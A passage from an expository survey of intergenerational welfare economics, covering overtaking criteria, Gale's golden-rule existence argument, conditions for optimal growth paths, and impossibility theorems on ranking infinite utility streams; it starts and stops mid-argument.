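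So no compensation c makes a and (c, a) equally good. The original stream is better at c = 0, the postponed stream is better at c = 1, and the two are unranked for every c in between. If these two streams are the only options and c = ½, neither is optimal and both are weakly maximal. Even at c = 0, where a ranks higher under overtaking, (0, a) is weakly maximal, because a's lead returns to zero every second period and so never stays above any positive margin.

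One reason to leave the middle cases unranked is that their ranking would depend on how the planner groups the years, which doesn't affect anyone's welfare. If the planner adds up utility over two-year periods, a becomes (1, 1, 1, ...) and (c, a) becomes (1 + c, 1, 1, ...), so the postponed stream is better for every positive c. If the first year stands alone and the two-year periods start in the second, a is again (1, 1, 1, ...) but (c, a) is (c, 1, 1, ...), so the original is better for every c below 1.

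The same accounting gives a reason to doubt the verdict at c = 0. Overtaking ranks a above (0, a) when the planner counts year by year, but with two-year periods from the start the two streams are identical. Overtaking prefers a only because a is ahead whenever the count stops in an odd year. The average-overtaking criterion in operations research averages the lead over time, but its ranking still depends on how the years are grouped. The lead averages ½ when the planner counts year by year, so a is still better, but it is always zero with two-year periods from the start.

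The same formula gives the loss from delay that Keynes described. If u rises towards bliss, u_T − c approaches bliss minus c. Under catching up, postponing the whole path therefore means losing one period of bliss, less the enjoyment c during the wait. Unlike the alternating stream, a stream approaching bliss converges, so its lead over the postponed stream converges too.

### Gale's existence argument

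The golden-rule level makes many growth problems behave more like Keynes's case. Gale studied an economy with a fixed, finite list of productive activities, whose output in each period supplies the inputs for the next. Limited labour bounds the scale of these activities. Utility in every period is the same strictly concave function of the activities' scales, so an average of two different activity plans gives more utility than the average of their utilities. The golden-rule programme is the plan with the highest utility among those the economy can repeat unchanged forever.

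Gale's main tool is a set of prices for the goods. He chose them so that the golden-rule programme has the largest possible sum of utility and profit in any single period. Any other choice of activities has a smaller sum, and the difference is its *value loss* for that period. Gale found it remarkable that the proof needed prices, even though the original problem concerns only goods and utilities.

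The economy in which savings of k become 2√k makes the calculation easy to follow. Let a year's utility be 2√c − 2, where c is that year's consumption. This is zero at the golden-rule level c = 1, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth 1, so the right price for capital is also 1. If the economy starts a year with savings k, consumes c and saves k′ for the next year, its utility is

2√c − 2 = k − k′ − (1 − √c)² − (1 − √k)².

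The two squares are the value loss. The first is the loss from consuming the wrong amount, and the second is the loss from having the wrong amount of capital. Adding this up over T years, all the savings cancel except the first and the last, and total utility is

initial savings − final savings − sum of value losses.

Savings and losses cannot be negative, so total utility measured from the golden-rule level cannot exceed the initial savings. This provides the upper bound that was missing when the golden rule replaced bliss. A plan may exceed the golden-rule level for a while, but only by consuming capital, which is limited.

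Gale calls a plan *good* if its total utility, measured in this way, does not fall without limit. Suppose the economy starts with savings of ¼, which produce an output of 1. It could stay there and consume 0.75 every year, but its total would then fall by about 0.27 a year forever, so the plan is not good. It could instead save its whole output in the first year, consuming nothing, and consume 1 every year afterwards, for a total of −2. Or it could build up its capital over two years, saving ½ and then 1. It would consume 0.5 and then about 0.41 before reaching the golden-rule level, for a total of about −1.30. After five years, the total from staying put is already lower than this.

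Every good plan approaches the golden rule. Its total utility stays above some level, so its value losses must have a finite sum and therefore shrink to zero. In the example, this forces both consumption and savings towards 1, and strict concavity has the same effect in Gale's general model. Final savings therefore have the same limit under all good plans, so the best good plan is the one with the smallest sum of value losses. Finding it is Ramsey's problem with value losses in place of shortfalls from bliss.

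Gale still had to prove that some plan attains the best total. He took the best plans for longer and longer finite horizons and showed that their limit is a good plan with its own sequence of bounded prices. At those prices, any plan that departs from the limiting plan incurs a value loss. A rival good plan's lead over the limiting plan is therefore the value of the difference between their stocks, minus the rival's accumulated losses. Since both plans approach the golden rule, the stock term shrinks to zero while the losses remain, so from some date on the rival stays behind. Plans that are not good fall infinitely far behind.

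It follows that an economy that already has the golden-rule stock should stay there. Gale pointed out that this is not a tautology, because the golden-rule programme is defined only as the best constant one. The theorem is needed to show that no plan that varies from year to year beats it.

Convergence to a single programme depends on treating all periods equally as well as on concavity. Gale reports that W. R. Sutherland, in his doctoral dissertation, studied the same kind of economy with discounting and found that the result no longer holds. One of Sutherland's examples has exactly one optimal constant programme, but an economy that starts anywhere else moves away from it, towards a cycle of producing on even days and consuming on odd days. Alternating streams can therefore arise from a sensible-looking economic problem.

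Related results appeared in control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time. *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* shows that, under general convexity assumptions and without discounting, "overtaking optimal" and "weakly overtaking optimal" paths exist, and that optimal paths converge to an optimal steady state.

### Eating a cake forever

Gale also gave an example with no best plan. Someone has one cake and must decide how much to eat each day, forever. Utility rises with the amount eaten and is strictly concave, and the cake neither grows nor spoils.

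If a plan involves eating some of the cake, its daily slices cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal slices would add up to more than one cake. The slices must therefore differ on some pair of consecutive days. Replacing both with their average leaves the rest of the plan unchanged and, by strict concavity, raises utility over the two days. From the second of those days onward, the new plan's total utility is higher by a fixed amount. Never eating any cake is worse still. For every plan, then, another is better by a lasting margin, so no plan is optimal or even weakly maximal.

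There may be no best plan even when every total is finite. Suppose that eating an amount c of the cake in a day gives utility c/(1 + c), which is less than c unless c is zero. Every plan then has a total below 1. Eating the cake in n equal daily slices gives n/(n + 1), which is ½ for one slice, 10/11 for ten and 100/101 for a hundred. The total can be made as close to 1 as one likes, but no plan reaches 1, so none is best. The same problem arises under any criterion that agrees with ordinary sums when plans differ on only finitely many days.

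The best plan for a fixed number of days gives no guidance either. Over T days, it is best to eat 1/T of the cake each day. As T increases, each day's slice approaches zero, so these plans converge to never eating any cake, which is the worst plan.

Value losses show where Gale's proof breaks down. At a price of 1 per cake, a plan's total utility is the amount of cake eaten so far minus the sum of value losses c − c/(1 + c). Smaller slices reduce the losses, and never eating removes them but leaves the whole cake. In the earlier economy, savings approached the same level under every good plan, so leftovers did not affect the comparison. Here, the stocks need not converge, because one plan can finish the cake while another leaves all of it.

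Gale explained why this does not contradict his theorem. The economy has two activities, eating and storing cake, but utility depends only on eating, so it is not strictly concave in the two together. If utility also depended on storing and were strictly concave in both activities, a best plan would exist.

Discounting also restores a best plan, but that plan depends heavily on the discount factor δ. If a slice of size c has utility √c, the best plan is to eat a fraction 1 − δ² of the remaining cake each day, or about 2 per cent for δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, this fraction goes to zero and the plan again approaches never eating.

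Koopmans concluded from problems of this kind, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that the ethical choice of an objective cannot be separated from the study of which paths are feasible. People who adopt principles without considering what the economy can do may search for an optimum that does not exist.

### Brock's axioms

In another 1970 paper, Brock derived the overtaking criterion from a set of axioms. He relied mainly on the axiom that the ranking of infinite streams must agree with their ranking over long finite horizons. Applying this axiom requires a way to compare streams over a finite horizon, and three of the four familiar conditions are enough to provide one.

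Finite anonymity makes (x, 0, 0, ...) and (0, x, 0, ...) equally good. Additivity allows subtracting the second stream from both, so (x, −x, 0, ...) is as good as a stream of zeros. Additivity then implies that transferring utility from one generation to another leaves any stream equally good. If two streams differ in only finitely many entries, a finite number of such transfers can move the whole difference to the first generation, and Strong Pareto then ranks the stream with the larger sum higher. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra later built a narrower criterion on these three conditions alone.

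The horizon axiom extends this to streams that differ forever by comparing shortened versions of them, with every entry after time T replaced by zero. If the shortened u is at least as good as the shortened v for every T from some time on, then u must be at least as good as v. If the shortened u is also better for infinitely many of those T, then u must be better. Since the shortened streams differ in only finitely many entries, we can compare them by their partial sums, which gives exactly the overtaking criterion.

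The axiom is appealing because it is hard to object to ranking one stream above another when planners with horizons of a thousand years, a million years and every longer period all agree that it is better. The axiom also explains why the criterion is incomplete. For the alternating stream with c between 0 and 1, planners with odd horizons disagree with planners with even ones, however long their horizons are, so the axiom does not apply.

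But the part of the axiom about "better" has the strange consequence that any stream of positive entries with a finite total ranks above the same stream postponed by one period, although their totals are equal. For example, u = (½, ¼, ⅛, ...) and its postponement (0, ½, ¼, ⅛, ...) both add up to 1. Up to any time T, the sum of u is larger by u's entry at T, which is positive, so overtaking ranks u higher.

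The postponed stream contains all the welfare in u. At each horizon it is one instalment behind, but that instalment keeps shrinking and is less than a millionth after twenty periods. A planner who believes, with Ramsey, that timing does not matter in itself has no reason to prefer u. Overtaking itself does not penalise delay when all entries after some period are zero. It ranks (½, ¼, ¼, 0, 0, ...) equal to its postponement, because the original stream's lead falls to zero after three periods and stays there.

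A defender of overtaking can reply that the preference is extremely weak. With a compensation c, the lead is u_T − c, so any positive c, however small, eventually makes the postponed stream better. The criterion is mistaken only when the totals are exactly equal, and the wrong choice then loses no total utility. The example is still a good reason to prefer catching up, under which the two streams are equally good because the lead tends to zero. Catching up satisfies the part of Brock's axiom about "at least as good" and violates only the part about "better", so a planner can drop the second part and still keep some agreement with long horizons.

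Conditions on the time horizon can lead to a ranking by long-run averages instead of running totals. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) combines consistency conditions of this kind with each of two weak forms of additivity, one for changes in a single generation's utility and the other for periodic streams. Each combination leads to the long-run average ranking on a restricted set of streams.

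## Sustained growth and the existence of a best path

Discounting gives every bounded stream a finite value, but some growing streams have infinite discounted sums. Suppose consumption starts at 1 and grows by 4 per cent a year, and utility equals consumption. With a discount factor of δ = 0.97, each year's discounted utility is 1.04 × 0.97 = 1.0088 times the previous year's. The hundredth term is about 2.4 times the first, and because the terms keep growing, their sum is infinite. There is also no effective horizon, because the terms after any date still add up to infinity.

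A lower discount factor solves the problem for this stream. With δ = 0.96, each term is 0.9984 times the one before, and the sum is 625. Curved utility can also solve it. If utility is the square root of consumption, it grows by only 1.98 per cent a year, so with δ = 0.97 the terms shrink and the sum is about 93. Logarithmic utility rises by a fixed amount each year, so any δ below 1 gives a finite sum.

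In a growth problem, however, the planner chooses how fast consumption grows. Saving more now allows faster growth later, so a finite total for one plan does not guarantee that a best plan exists.

### The simplest growth model

Suppose an economy starts with capital k. Each year the planner consumes some of the capital, and every unit left over becomes A units the next year, where A is greater than 1. Consumption c gives utility

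c^(1−η)/(1−η)

or ln c if η = 1. The number η measures how sharply utility curves. An extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η), so if η = 2, it is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

Giving up a little consumption in year t costs c_t^(−η) per unit. Each unit saved becomes A units in year t + 1, with a discounted value of δA × c_(t+1)^(−η). Under a best plan the cost and the gain are equal, because otherwise the planner could do better by moving consumption between the two years. Consumption must therefore grow each year by the factor

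g = (δA)^(1/η).

The planner also has to be able to afford this. A unit of consumption t years from now uses up only 1/A^t units of today's capital, so a plan is feasible if

c₁ + c₂/A + c₃/A² + ... ≤ k.

When consumption grows by the factor g, each term is g/A times the one before, and the sum is c₁/(1 − g/A). The planner can use up exactly k by consuming the fraction 1 − g/A of the remaining capital every year. This works only if g is less than A, since otherwise the plan would need an infinite amount of capital. Substituting for g turns this into the existence condition

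δA^(1−η) < 1.

When the condition holds, no rival plan is better than the proposed one. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so a rival plan's gain in any year is at most its extra consumption times marginal utility under the proposed plan. Discounted marginal utility under the proposed plan falls by the factor A each year, and so does the initial capital needed for a unit of consumption. The rival's total gain is therefore at most a constant times the extra initial capital it uses. The proposed plan already uses all the initial capital, so that gain can't be positive.

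The condition is easier to understand as a version of the cake problem. Let s_t be the slice of initial capital that pays for consumption in year t, so that c_t = s_t × A^(t−1). The slices can add up to at most k, and the discounted utility of year t is

(δA^(1−η))^(t−1) × s_t^(1−η)/(1−η).

This is the utility of eating a slice s_t from a cake that doesn't grow, with δA^(1−η) as the discount factor. Growth makes a postponed slice larger, which favours waiting. It also makes later generations richer, so each extra unit is worth less to them. If η is below 1, the first effect is stronger and growth works against discounting. If η is above 1, growth has the same effect as additional discounting.

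With A = 1.04, the condition gives these limits on δ:

| η | Utility | A best plan exists if δ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | 0.962 |
| ½ | 2√c | 0.981 |
| 1 | ln c | 1 |
| 2 | −1/c | 1.04 |

With linear utility and δ below 0.962, the best plan is to consume everything immediately. With δ = 0.97, delaying all consumption by another year always raises its discounted value by 0.9 per cent, so there is no best plan. When η = 2, a best plan exists even if the planner gives each year up to 4 per cent more weight than the year before.

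### Growth without discounting

If the planner counts all years equally, δ is 1 and the condition becomes A^(1−η) < 1. Since A is greater than 1, this holds exactly when η is above 1.

With A = 1.04, η = 2 and an initial capital of 100, consumption grows by a factor of √1.04 a year, or about 1.98 per cent, and the planner consumes about 1.94 per cent of the capital each year. In the first year the planner consumes 1.94 and saves 98.06, which becomes 101.98. Yearly utilities are −1/1.94, −1/1.98, and so on, and their undiscounted sum is about −26.5.

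The sum converges because utility has an upper limit of zero, which corresponds to Ramsey's bliss, and consumption grows fast enough for the total shortfall to be finite. The economy also saves close to the amount given by Ramsey's rule, which in continuous time is a fraction 1/η of income, or half when η = 2. In the first year, capital earns about 3.92, of which the economy consumes 1.94 and saves 1.98.

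The economy could instead keep its capital at 100 and consume about 3.85 every year. That is almost twice what the growing plan provides at first, but utility stays at −0.26 forever, so total utility falls without limit. The growing plan provides more consumption from the 36th year, and its running total of utility is higher from the 82nd. Treating everyone equally therefore requires the first generations to give up substantial consumption.

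### Endless postponement

With η = ½, by contrast, the planner always does better by waiting longer. Consuming all 100 units immediately gives a utility of 20. Waiting 35 years and then consuming everything gives about 39.7, and waiting 100 years gives about 142. Utility grows without limit as the wait lengthens, but waiting forever gives zero utility.

No plan that spreads consumption over time is best. Under a best plan, consumption would have to grow by a factor of 1.04², or 8.16 per cent, a year, but capital can grow by at most 4 per cent. In any feasible plan that consumes something, consumption must therefore grow more slowly than 8.16 per cent a year between some pair of years. Moving a little consumption from the earlier year to the later one then improves the plan by a lasting margin, just as evening out two slices did with Gale's cake.

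Logarithmic utility is the borderline case. With η = 1 and δ = 1, the factor δA^(1−η) is exactly 1, so the planner again faces the problem of dividing a cake without discounting. The best plan for any finite horizon sets aside an equal share of the initial capital for each year. With 100 units and a horizon of 100 years, consumption starts at 1 and reaches about 49 in the last year. With a horizon of 1,000 years, it starts at 0.1 and reaches about ten quadrillion.

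Magill (1981) described the same pattern in *On a Class of Variational Problems Arising in Mathematical Economics*. When an economy with one good has no optimal plan, consumption falls towards zero at every fixed date and rises towards infinity at the final date as the horizon lengthens. Magill called the limit of these plans "the worst possible path", because the planner keeps accumulating capital and gets nothing for it.

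### General conditions for a best path

Magill's own condition covers economies with many goods, in which producers can scale every process up or down. Under some regularity assumptions, an optimal plan exists if the discount rate exceeds (1 − η) times the economy's highest possible growth rate. With one good, no optimal plan exists if the discount rate is below that level. This is the condition δA^(1−η) < 1 expressed in rates. With 4 per cent growth and η = ½, the planner has to discount by more than about 2 per cent a year.

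Magill interpreted the condition as a form of impatience. If one plan is better than another, adding extra consumption to the worse plan must not reverse the ranking, provided the extra consumption starts late enough and the economy could produce it. The undiscounted sum with η = 2 meets this requirement because utility can never rise above zero, so improvements in the distant future can add only a little to the total. Damage to the distant future can still reduce the total without limit, which the requirement allows because it covers only gains.

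Becker, Boyd and Sung (1989), in *Recursive Utility and Optimal Capital Accumulation, I*, found that the shape of utility matters only at very high consumption. For utility functions that are never negative, they define an exponent as the power of consumption that utility resembles as consumption grows without limit. If capital can grow no faster than a given rate, a best path exists when that rate times the exponent is below the discount rate. For c^(1−η)/(1−η) with η below 1, the exponent is 1 − η, so the condition is the same as Magill's. The logarithm has an exponent of zero, so any positive discount rate is enough, provided some plan has a finite total. Becker and colleagues note similar discrete-time results by Daniel McFadden in 1967 and by Brock and Gale (1969) in *Optimal growth under factor augmenting progress*.

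These conditions combine the discount rate, the curvature of utility and the productivity of capital. Becker and colleagues show that such a condition cannot, in general, be separated into one requirement on preferences and another on technology. For example, a planner with utility 2√c and δ = 0.97 has a best plan if capital earns 4 per cent a year but none if it earns 7 per cent. With a positive discount rate, a requirement on only one of the two is enough in two extreme cases. If utility is bounded, every plan has a finite total whatever the technology. If there is a limit to the capital an economy can sustain, steady plans have finite totals whatever the utility function.

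### When the population grows

Population growth raises the same difficulty even if nobody becomes richer. Koopmans (1965), in *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, studied a planner who adds up utility per head in an economy whose population grows at a steady rate. He found that zero is the lowest discount rate for which an optimal path exists. Edmond Malinvaud, in another chapter of the same volume, *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, also found an optimum for positive and zero rates but none for negative ones.

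A negative discount rate, which makes later years count for more, arises when the population is growing and a planner gives every person equal weight. The planner multiplies each year's utility per head by the size of the population. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, this is the same as discounting utility per head at minus 1 per cent. For an optimal path to exist in Koopmans's economy with that growth, the planner must discount each person's welfare by at least 1 per cent a year.

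The reason is again that waiting is always better. Suppose the economy from the previous section, in which savings of k become 2√k, starts at the golden-rule level, saving 1 and consuming 1 each year. The planner saves an extra 0.01 one year and plans to consume it later. Holding the extra capital lowers consumption by only about 0.000025 a year. If the weight on utility rises by 1 per cent a year, waiting another year raises the value of eventually consuming the extra 0.01 by about 0.0001, four times the loss from holding it. The planner therefore always does better by waiting one more year, but a planner who waits forever gives up consumption and gets nothing in return.

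In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans concluded that an endless future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He thought this might shock welfare economists, who had met no such obstacle when dividing goods among a finite population. Koopmans blamed the assumption that the population grows indefinitely. An infinite number of people could not be the whole explanation, since Ramsey had found a fair solution for a population of constant size, which also adds up to infinitely many people over time.

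Even indefinite growth doesn't always cause this problem. In Koopmans's economy, diminishing returns to capital limit consumption per head, so later people are no richer. Suppose instead that capital always earns 4 per cent, the population grows by 1 per cent a year and η = 2. Capital per head then grows by a factor of up to 1.04/1.01, or about 1.030, a year, and the weight on utility per head grows by a factor of 1.01. Substituting these for A and δ in the existence condition gives 1.01/1.030, or about 0.98, which is below 1, so a best path exists even though everybody counts equally. With a 4 per cent return and η = 2, a best path exists as long as the population grows by less than about 1.98 per cent a year.

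Koopmans thought that the choice of an objective depends on which paths are feasible, and he accordingly discussed his result under the heading "Adjusting preferences to opportunities". He suggested making preferences more flexible, either by letting the discount factor depend on how well off people are or by allowing a present preference for keeping future preferences open. He did not settle whether either would work.

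Adjusting ethics in this way makes the weight given to later generations depend on technology. If a new technology raised the return on capital from 4 to 7 per cent, the planner with utility 2√c and δ = 0.97 would have to discount later generations more heavily to have a best plan, even though their moral importance had not changed. The lack of a best plan also doesn't show that the planner ranked any two plans wrongly, because each postponement may be a real improvement in a series that never ends. But this is little help to someone who has to choose. In some cake problems a planner can get within 1 per cent of the upper limit on the total, but here the totals have no upper limit.

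### Too much capital

Some plans are wasteful whatever the planner thinks about discounting. A plan is *efficient* if no other feasible plan provides at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. If utility rises with consumption, Strong Pareto alone rules out choosing an inefficient plan.

With a constant return on capital, a plan is efficient exactly when it uses up all the initial capital. Consuming 1 unit a year forever at a return of 4 per cent uses 1 + 1/1.04 + 1/1.04² + ... = 26 units of the initial capital. An economy that starts with 100 units and follows this plan wastes the other 74, although it throws nothing away in any particular year.

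When returns diminish, a plan is inefficient if, from some date on, its capital stock stays above the golden-rule stock by at least a fixed amount. This result is the *Phelps–Koopmans theorem*. *Inefficiency and the Golden Rule* (Mitra and Ray, 2012) reports that Edmund Phelps conjectured it in 1962, Koopmans proved it, and Phelps published it in 1965.

The proof reduces the capital stock by the same small amount at every date from then on, keeping it at or above the golden-rule stock. In the first year of the change, people can consume the capital they no longer need to save. In later years, they have less capital to produce with but also less to replace. Above the golden-rule stock, the saving on replacement is at least as large as the loss of output, so people in the first year consume more and nobody in later years consumes less than they would have without the change.

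The economy in which savings of k become 2√k shows how large the waste can be. If it saves 2¼ each year, it produces 3 and consumes 0.75. Every generation would be better off if it instead consumed 2 and saved 1 in one year, then consumed 1 and saved 1 every year after that.

Over a finite horizon, both plans could be efficient. In the final year there is no reason to save, so the economy with the larger stock would consume its whole output of 3, while the other would consume only 2. People in that last year would be worse off if the economy had reduced its capital. With an endless horizon there is no last year, so nobody benefits from the extra capital. A plan can therefore be wasteful even if each generation uses everything it inherits productively.

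Efficiency is a weak requirement, though. Consuming all the capital in the first year is efficient, because any other plan gives the first generation less. To rule that out, the planner needs a criterion that weighs one generation's loss against another's gain.

Discounting keeps planners from accumulating too much in standard models with diminishing returns. In the 2√k economy, a discounting planner's savings converge to δ², which is 0.98 for δ = 0.99 and always less than the golden-rule stock of 1. In *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Ray therefore asks why the theorem was worth proving. He quotes Tapan Mitra's suggestion that Phelps was thinking of undiscounted growth or was undecided about discounting.

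The theorem also depends on the technology. Mitra and Ray prove that it holds only if net output, meaning output minus the capital needed to replace the stock, never rises again between the golden-rule stock and the largest stock the economy can sustain. Net output could rise there if, for example, a more productive technique became worthwhile only on a large scale. For such an economy, Mitra and Ray construct an efficient plan that cycles forever between a stock just above the golden-rule level and a much larger one. A rival plan with slightly less capital falls further behind each time the cycle reaches its upper stage, where less capital means less net output, and eventually runs out of capital.

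Ray shows that staying above the golden-rule stock forever can be optimal even with discounting, for any δ above about 0.755. But his example requires a utility function under which extra consumption becomes more valuable as people consume more. If utility is strictly concave, every optimal path in his model converges to a stock no higher than the lowest golden-rule stock.

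## Which conditions cannot be combined

Discounting ranks every pair of bounded streams but violates finite anonymity, which overtaking satisfies while leaving some pairs unranked. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond, investigating whether a complete ranking could avoid impatience, found that none satisfies finite anonymity, Strong Pareto and continuity together. Economists later dropped continuity, but most of the conflict between the other conditions remained.

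### Diamond's theorem

Like Koopmans, Diamond measured the distance between two streams by the largest gap between them at any single date. Suppose a sequence of streams gets arbitrarily close to u by this measure. Continuity requires that if every stream in the sequence is at least as good as v, then so is u, and that if v is at least as good as every stream in the sequence, then v is at least as good as u. Lauwers notes that Diamond attributed the theorem to Yaari.

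The conflict appears in a stream whose entries include every rational number from 0 to 1, with the 0 in first place. Suppose we choose a hundred other generations that have 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1. We give the first generation the 1 and move each of the hundred down one step, so the first generation gains 1 and the others lose 0.01 each. This only rearranges finitely many entries, so by finite anonymity the new stream is as good as the old one.

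If each step is a millionth, a million generations each lose a millionth. As the steps shrink, the rearranged streams approach one in which the first generation has 1 and no generation has lost anything. Continuity implies that this limiting stream is only as good as the original, but Strong Pareto implies that it is better.

This argument does not assume completeness, so it also applies to criteria that leave some pairs of streams unranked. It does not rule out overtaking, because overtaking violates continuity. Overtaking ranks every rearranged stream equal to the original, but ranks the limit of these rearranged streams strictly above the original.

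Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed in 2003 that the conflict remains for complete rankings even under *weak Pareto*, which requires a stream to be ranked higher only when every generation gains. But continuity is easy to give up. Lauwers points out that it depends on how one measures distance, and that under one extreme measure every ranking is continuous.

### No numbers for streams

Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, dropped the assumption of continuity and proved that no way of assigning a number to every stream gives a ranking that satisfies both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if every entry is 0 or 1.

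The proof constructs more separate intervals than can fit on the number line. It assigns each generation a different rational number between 0 and 1, using every such rational. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let u(p) be the stream with a 1 for each generation whose rational is below p and a 0 for the rest. Let v(p) be the same stream with its earliest 0 raised to 1. By Strong Pareto, v(p) gets a higher number than u(p), so the two numbers are the endpoints of an interval.

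For any real number q larger than p, the stream u(q) has a 1 wherever u(p) does, and also at the infinitely many dates whose rationals lie between p and q. The stream v(p) has just one more 1 than u(p). If that extra 1 is not already at one of these dates, swapping it into one leaves the number assigned to v(p) unchanged, by finite anonymity. Either way, u(q) is at least as high as the resulting stream at every date and higher at some, so its number exceeds that of v(p). The interval for q therefore lies entirely above the interval for p.

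This gives one interval for every real number between 0 and 1, and no two overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rationals as reals. This is impossible because the reals, unlike the rationals, cannot be listed one after another.

Crespo and colleagues extended the result to a weaker Pareto condition, which need not rank a stream higher when only finitely many generations gain. The result therefore holds even without requiring that one generation's gain improve an endless stream.

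A planner can still rank options without assigning them numbers. For example, we can rank pairs of real numbers the way a dictionary orders words, comparing the first numbers and using the second only to break ties. This ranking is complete, but we cannot reproduce it by giving each pair a single real number. Basu and Mitra's theorem therefore leaves open whether some complete ranking satisfies both conditions.

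### A ranking nobody can describe

Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already proved in 1980 that some complete ranking agrees with every comparison in the partial ranking that the two conditions imply by themselves. This partial ranking, the *Suppes–Sen grading principle*, puts stream u at least as high as stream v if finitely many swaps of values between dates can turn u into a stream that is at least as high as v at every date.

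His proof uses a general result that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The idea is to take an unranked pair, declare one stream better, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until no unranked pairs remain. But there are uncountably many pairs, and the proof gives no rule for deciding them. It relies on the Axiom of Choice, which implies that a full set of decisions exists but does not specify any of them.

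Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that every proof would need something of this kind, and William Zame in 2007 and Lauwers in 2010 confirmed it. A thought experiment with coins suggests why. Suppose that a complete ranking satisfies both conditions, and that fair coin tosses determine every entry of two streams, u and v, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. What is the probability that u is better than v?

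- By symmetry, it equals the probability that v is better than u.
- By finite anonymity, rearranging finitely many dates never changes the verdict. Probability theory says that such an event has probability 0 or 1. The two probabilities are equal and cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams are almost certainly equally good.
- Turning over the first coin of v gives a stream that is just as random, so it too is almost certainly as good as u. Then v and the altered v are equally good, although they differ at exactly one date. Strong Pareto forbids this.

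The event "u is better than v" must therefore have no defined probability. Such an event is a non-measurable set, and proving that one exists requires a strong form of the Axiom of Choice. Zame showed that every complete ranking of this kind produces a non-measurable set.

Lauwers instead derived a *non-Ramsey set*. Such a set amounts to a way of colouring every infinite set of dates red or blue so that each infinite set contains infinite subsets of both colours. His theorem covers streams of zeros and ones and assumes a Pareto condition that requires a strict improvement only when infinitely many generations gain.

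Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, summarise these results in terms of a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which allows an endless sequence of choices where each may depend on the one before. This axiom is enough for almost all the mathematics economists use, but not for proving that Svensson's ranking exists. They cite a 2024 survey by Marcus Pivato and Fleurbaey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, for the state of the field.

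Greinecker and Nielsen corrected Zame, who had also claimed that finite anonymity makes any ranking extremely indecisive, meaning that the pairs of streams it fails to rank strictly can never form a small set. They modified Svensson's proof to obtain a ranking in which two streams tie only if finitely many swaps turn one into the other. If streams u and v are generated by coin tosses, this ranking places one strictly above the other with probability 1, but the probability that u is better still does not exist. Zame had shown that neither the set of pairs with u better nor the set with v better contains a measurable set of positive probability. He inferred that their union contains none either, which does not follow when the two sets are non-measurable. His other theorems stand because they use this inference only for measurable sets.

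### Choosing without a complete ranking

Suppose a planner must choose between the alternating stream a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and its postponement (0, a) = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The Suppes–Sen principle does not rank them, because finitely many swaps leave both streams alternating from some point on. Svensson's method yields complete rankings, but some put a first, some put (0, a) first, and some rank them equally, so knowing that these rankings exist doesn't help the planner choose. Lauwers concludes that Svensson's proof "contributes almost nothing" to the discussion of how to order streams.

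No formula or procedure can rank every pair of streams for her while respecting both conditions, but she doesn't have to rank them all. The theorems concern the set of all streams, or at least all streams of zeros and ones, and most of those follow no pattern that anybody could write down. Explicit complete rankings exist on smaller sets. For example, if every available plan ends in a constant level of utility, overtaking ranks every pair. The difference between two such streams is eventually constant, so either one running total pulls ahead forever or the gap between the totals stops changing.

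Another option is to weaken one of the conditions. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, call one stream better than another if it is no lower at any date and higher at all but finitely many. They prove that a numerical function can satisfy this condition and finite anonymity exactly when the possible utility levels contain no copy of the integers. Such a copy is a chain that rises forever in one direction and falls forever in the other, such as ..., ⅛, ¼, ½, ¾, ⅞, .... The function therefore exists if the levels are 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., but not if every number between 0 and 1 is possible. In the second case, complete rankings satisfying both conditions exist but are again non-constructive.

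For whole-number levels, their function counts the generations at the lowest level and ranks the stream with fewer as better. If the counts are equal, it moves up a level, and it stops at the first level with infinitely many generations. The function satisfies stationarity and ignores the order of the dates completely. But it ranks stream a as exactly as good as a stream of zeros, because both have infinitely many generations at 0. This is a serious drawback for a planner who cares about the half of all generations that are better off in stream a.

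*On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) replaces equal treatment of dates with Strong Equity, a condition that favors the worse-off. Under Strong Equity, a change that brings two generations' utilities closer together is an improvement if the worse-off generation gains and remains the worse-off of the two, however much the other loses. If every set of possible utility levels has a lowest member, as with 0, 1, 2, ..., Dubey and Laguzzi can describe a complete ranking that satisfies both Strong Equity and Strong Pareto.

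The ranking goes through the levels from lowest to highest and, at each level, through the generations in order of date. It stops at the first generation that is above the level in one stream but not in the other, and the better stream is the one where that generation is above the level. This puts (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), because the first generation is above level 0 only in the first stream. The ranking can compare every pair of streams only because it gives earlier generations absolute priority in breaking ties, which finite anonymity was meant to prevent.

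### Rearranging infinitely many entries

Since finite anonymity does not settle how a compares with (0, a), one might try allowing every rearrangement, finite or infinite. This *strong anonymity* contradicts Strong Pareto. The alternating stream has infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, and so does

(1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

We can rearrange a into this stream by matching the first 1 in a with the first 1 in the stream, the second with the second, and so on, and doing the same for the zeros. By strong anonymity, the two are equally good. But the new stream has a 1 at the second date, where a has a 0, and agrees with a everywhere else.

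Limiting how far entries can move would not remove the conflict, since no entry moved more than two places. The conflict arises because the chain of moves never returns to its start. The 0 at date 2 goes to date 4, the 0 at date 4 goes to date 6, and so on, so no 0 ever has to fill the vacated place.

Strong anonymity also ignores proportions. Lauwers compares a stream in which 99 of every 100 generations are at level 1 and the rest are at level 0 with a stream in which only one of every 100 is at level 1. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so they are equally good under strong anonymity.

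Weak Pareto fails too. Fleurbaey and Michel compared these streams:

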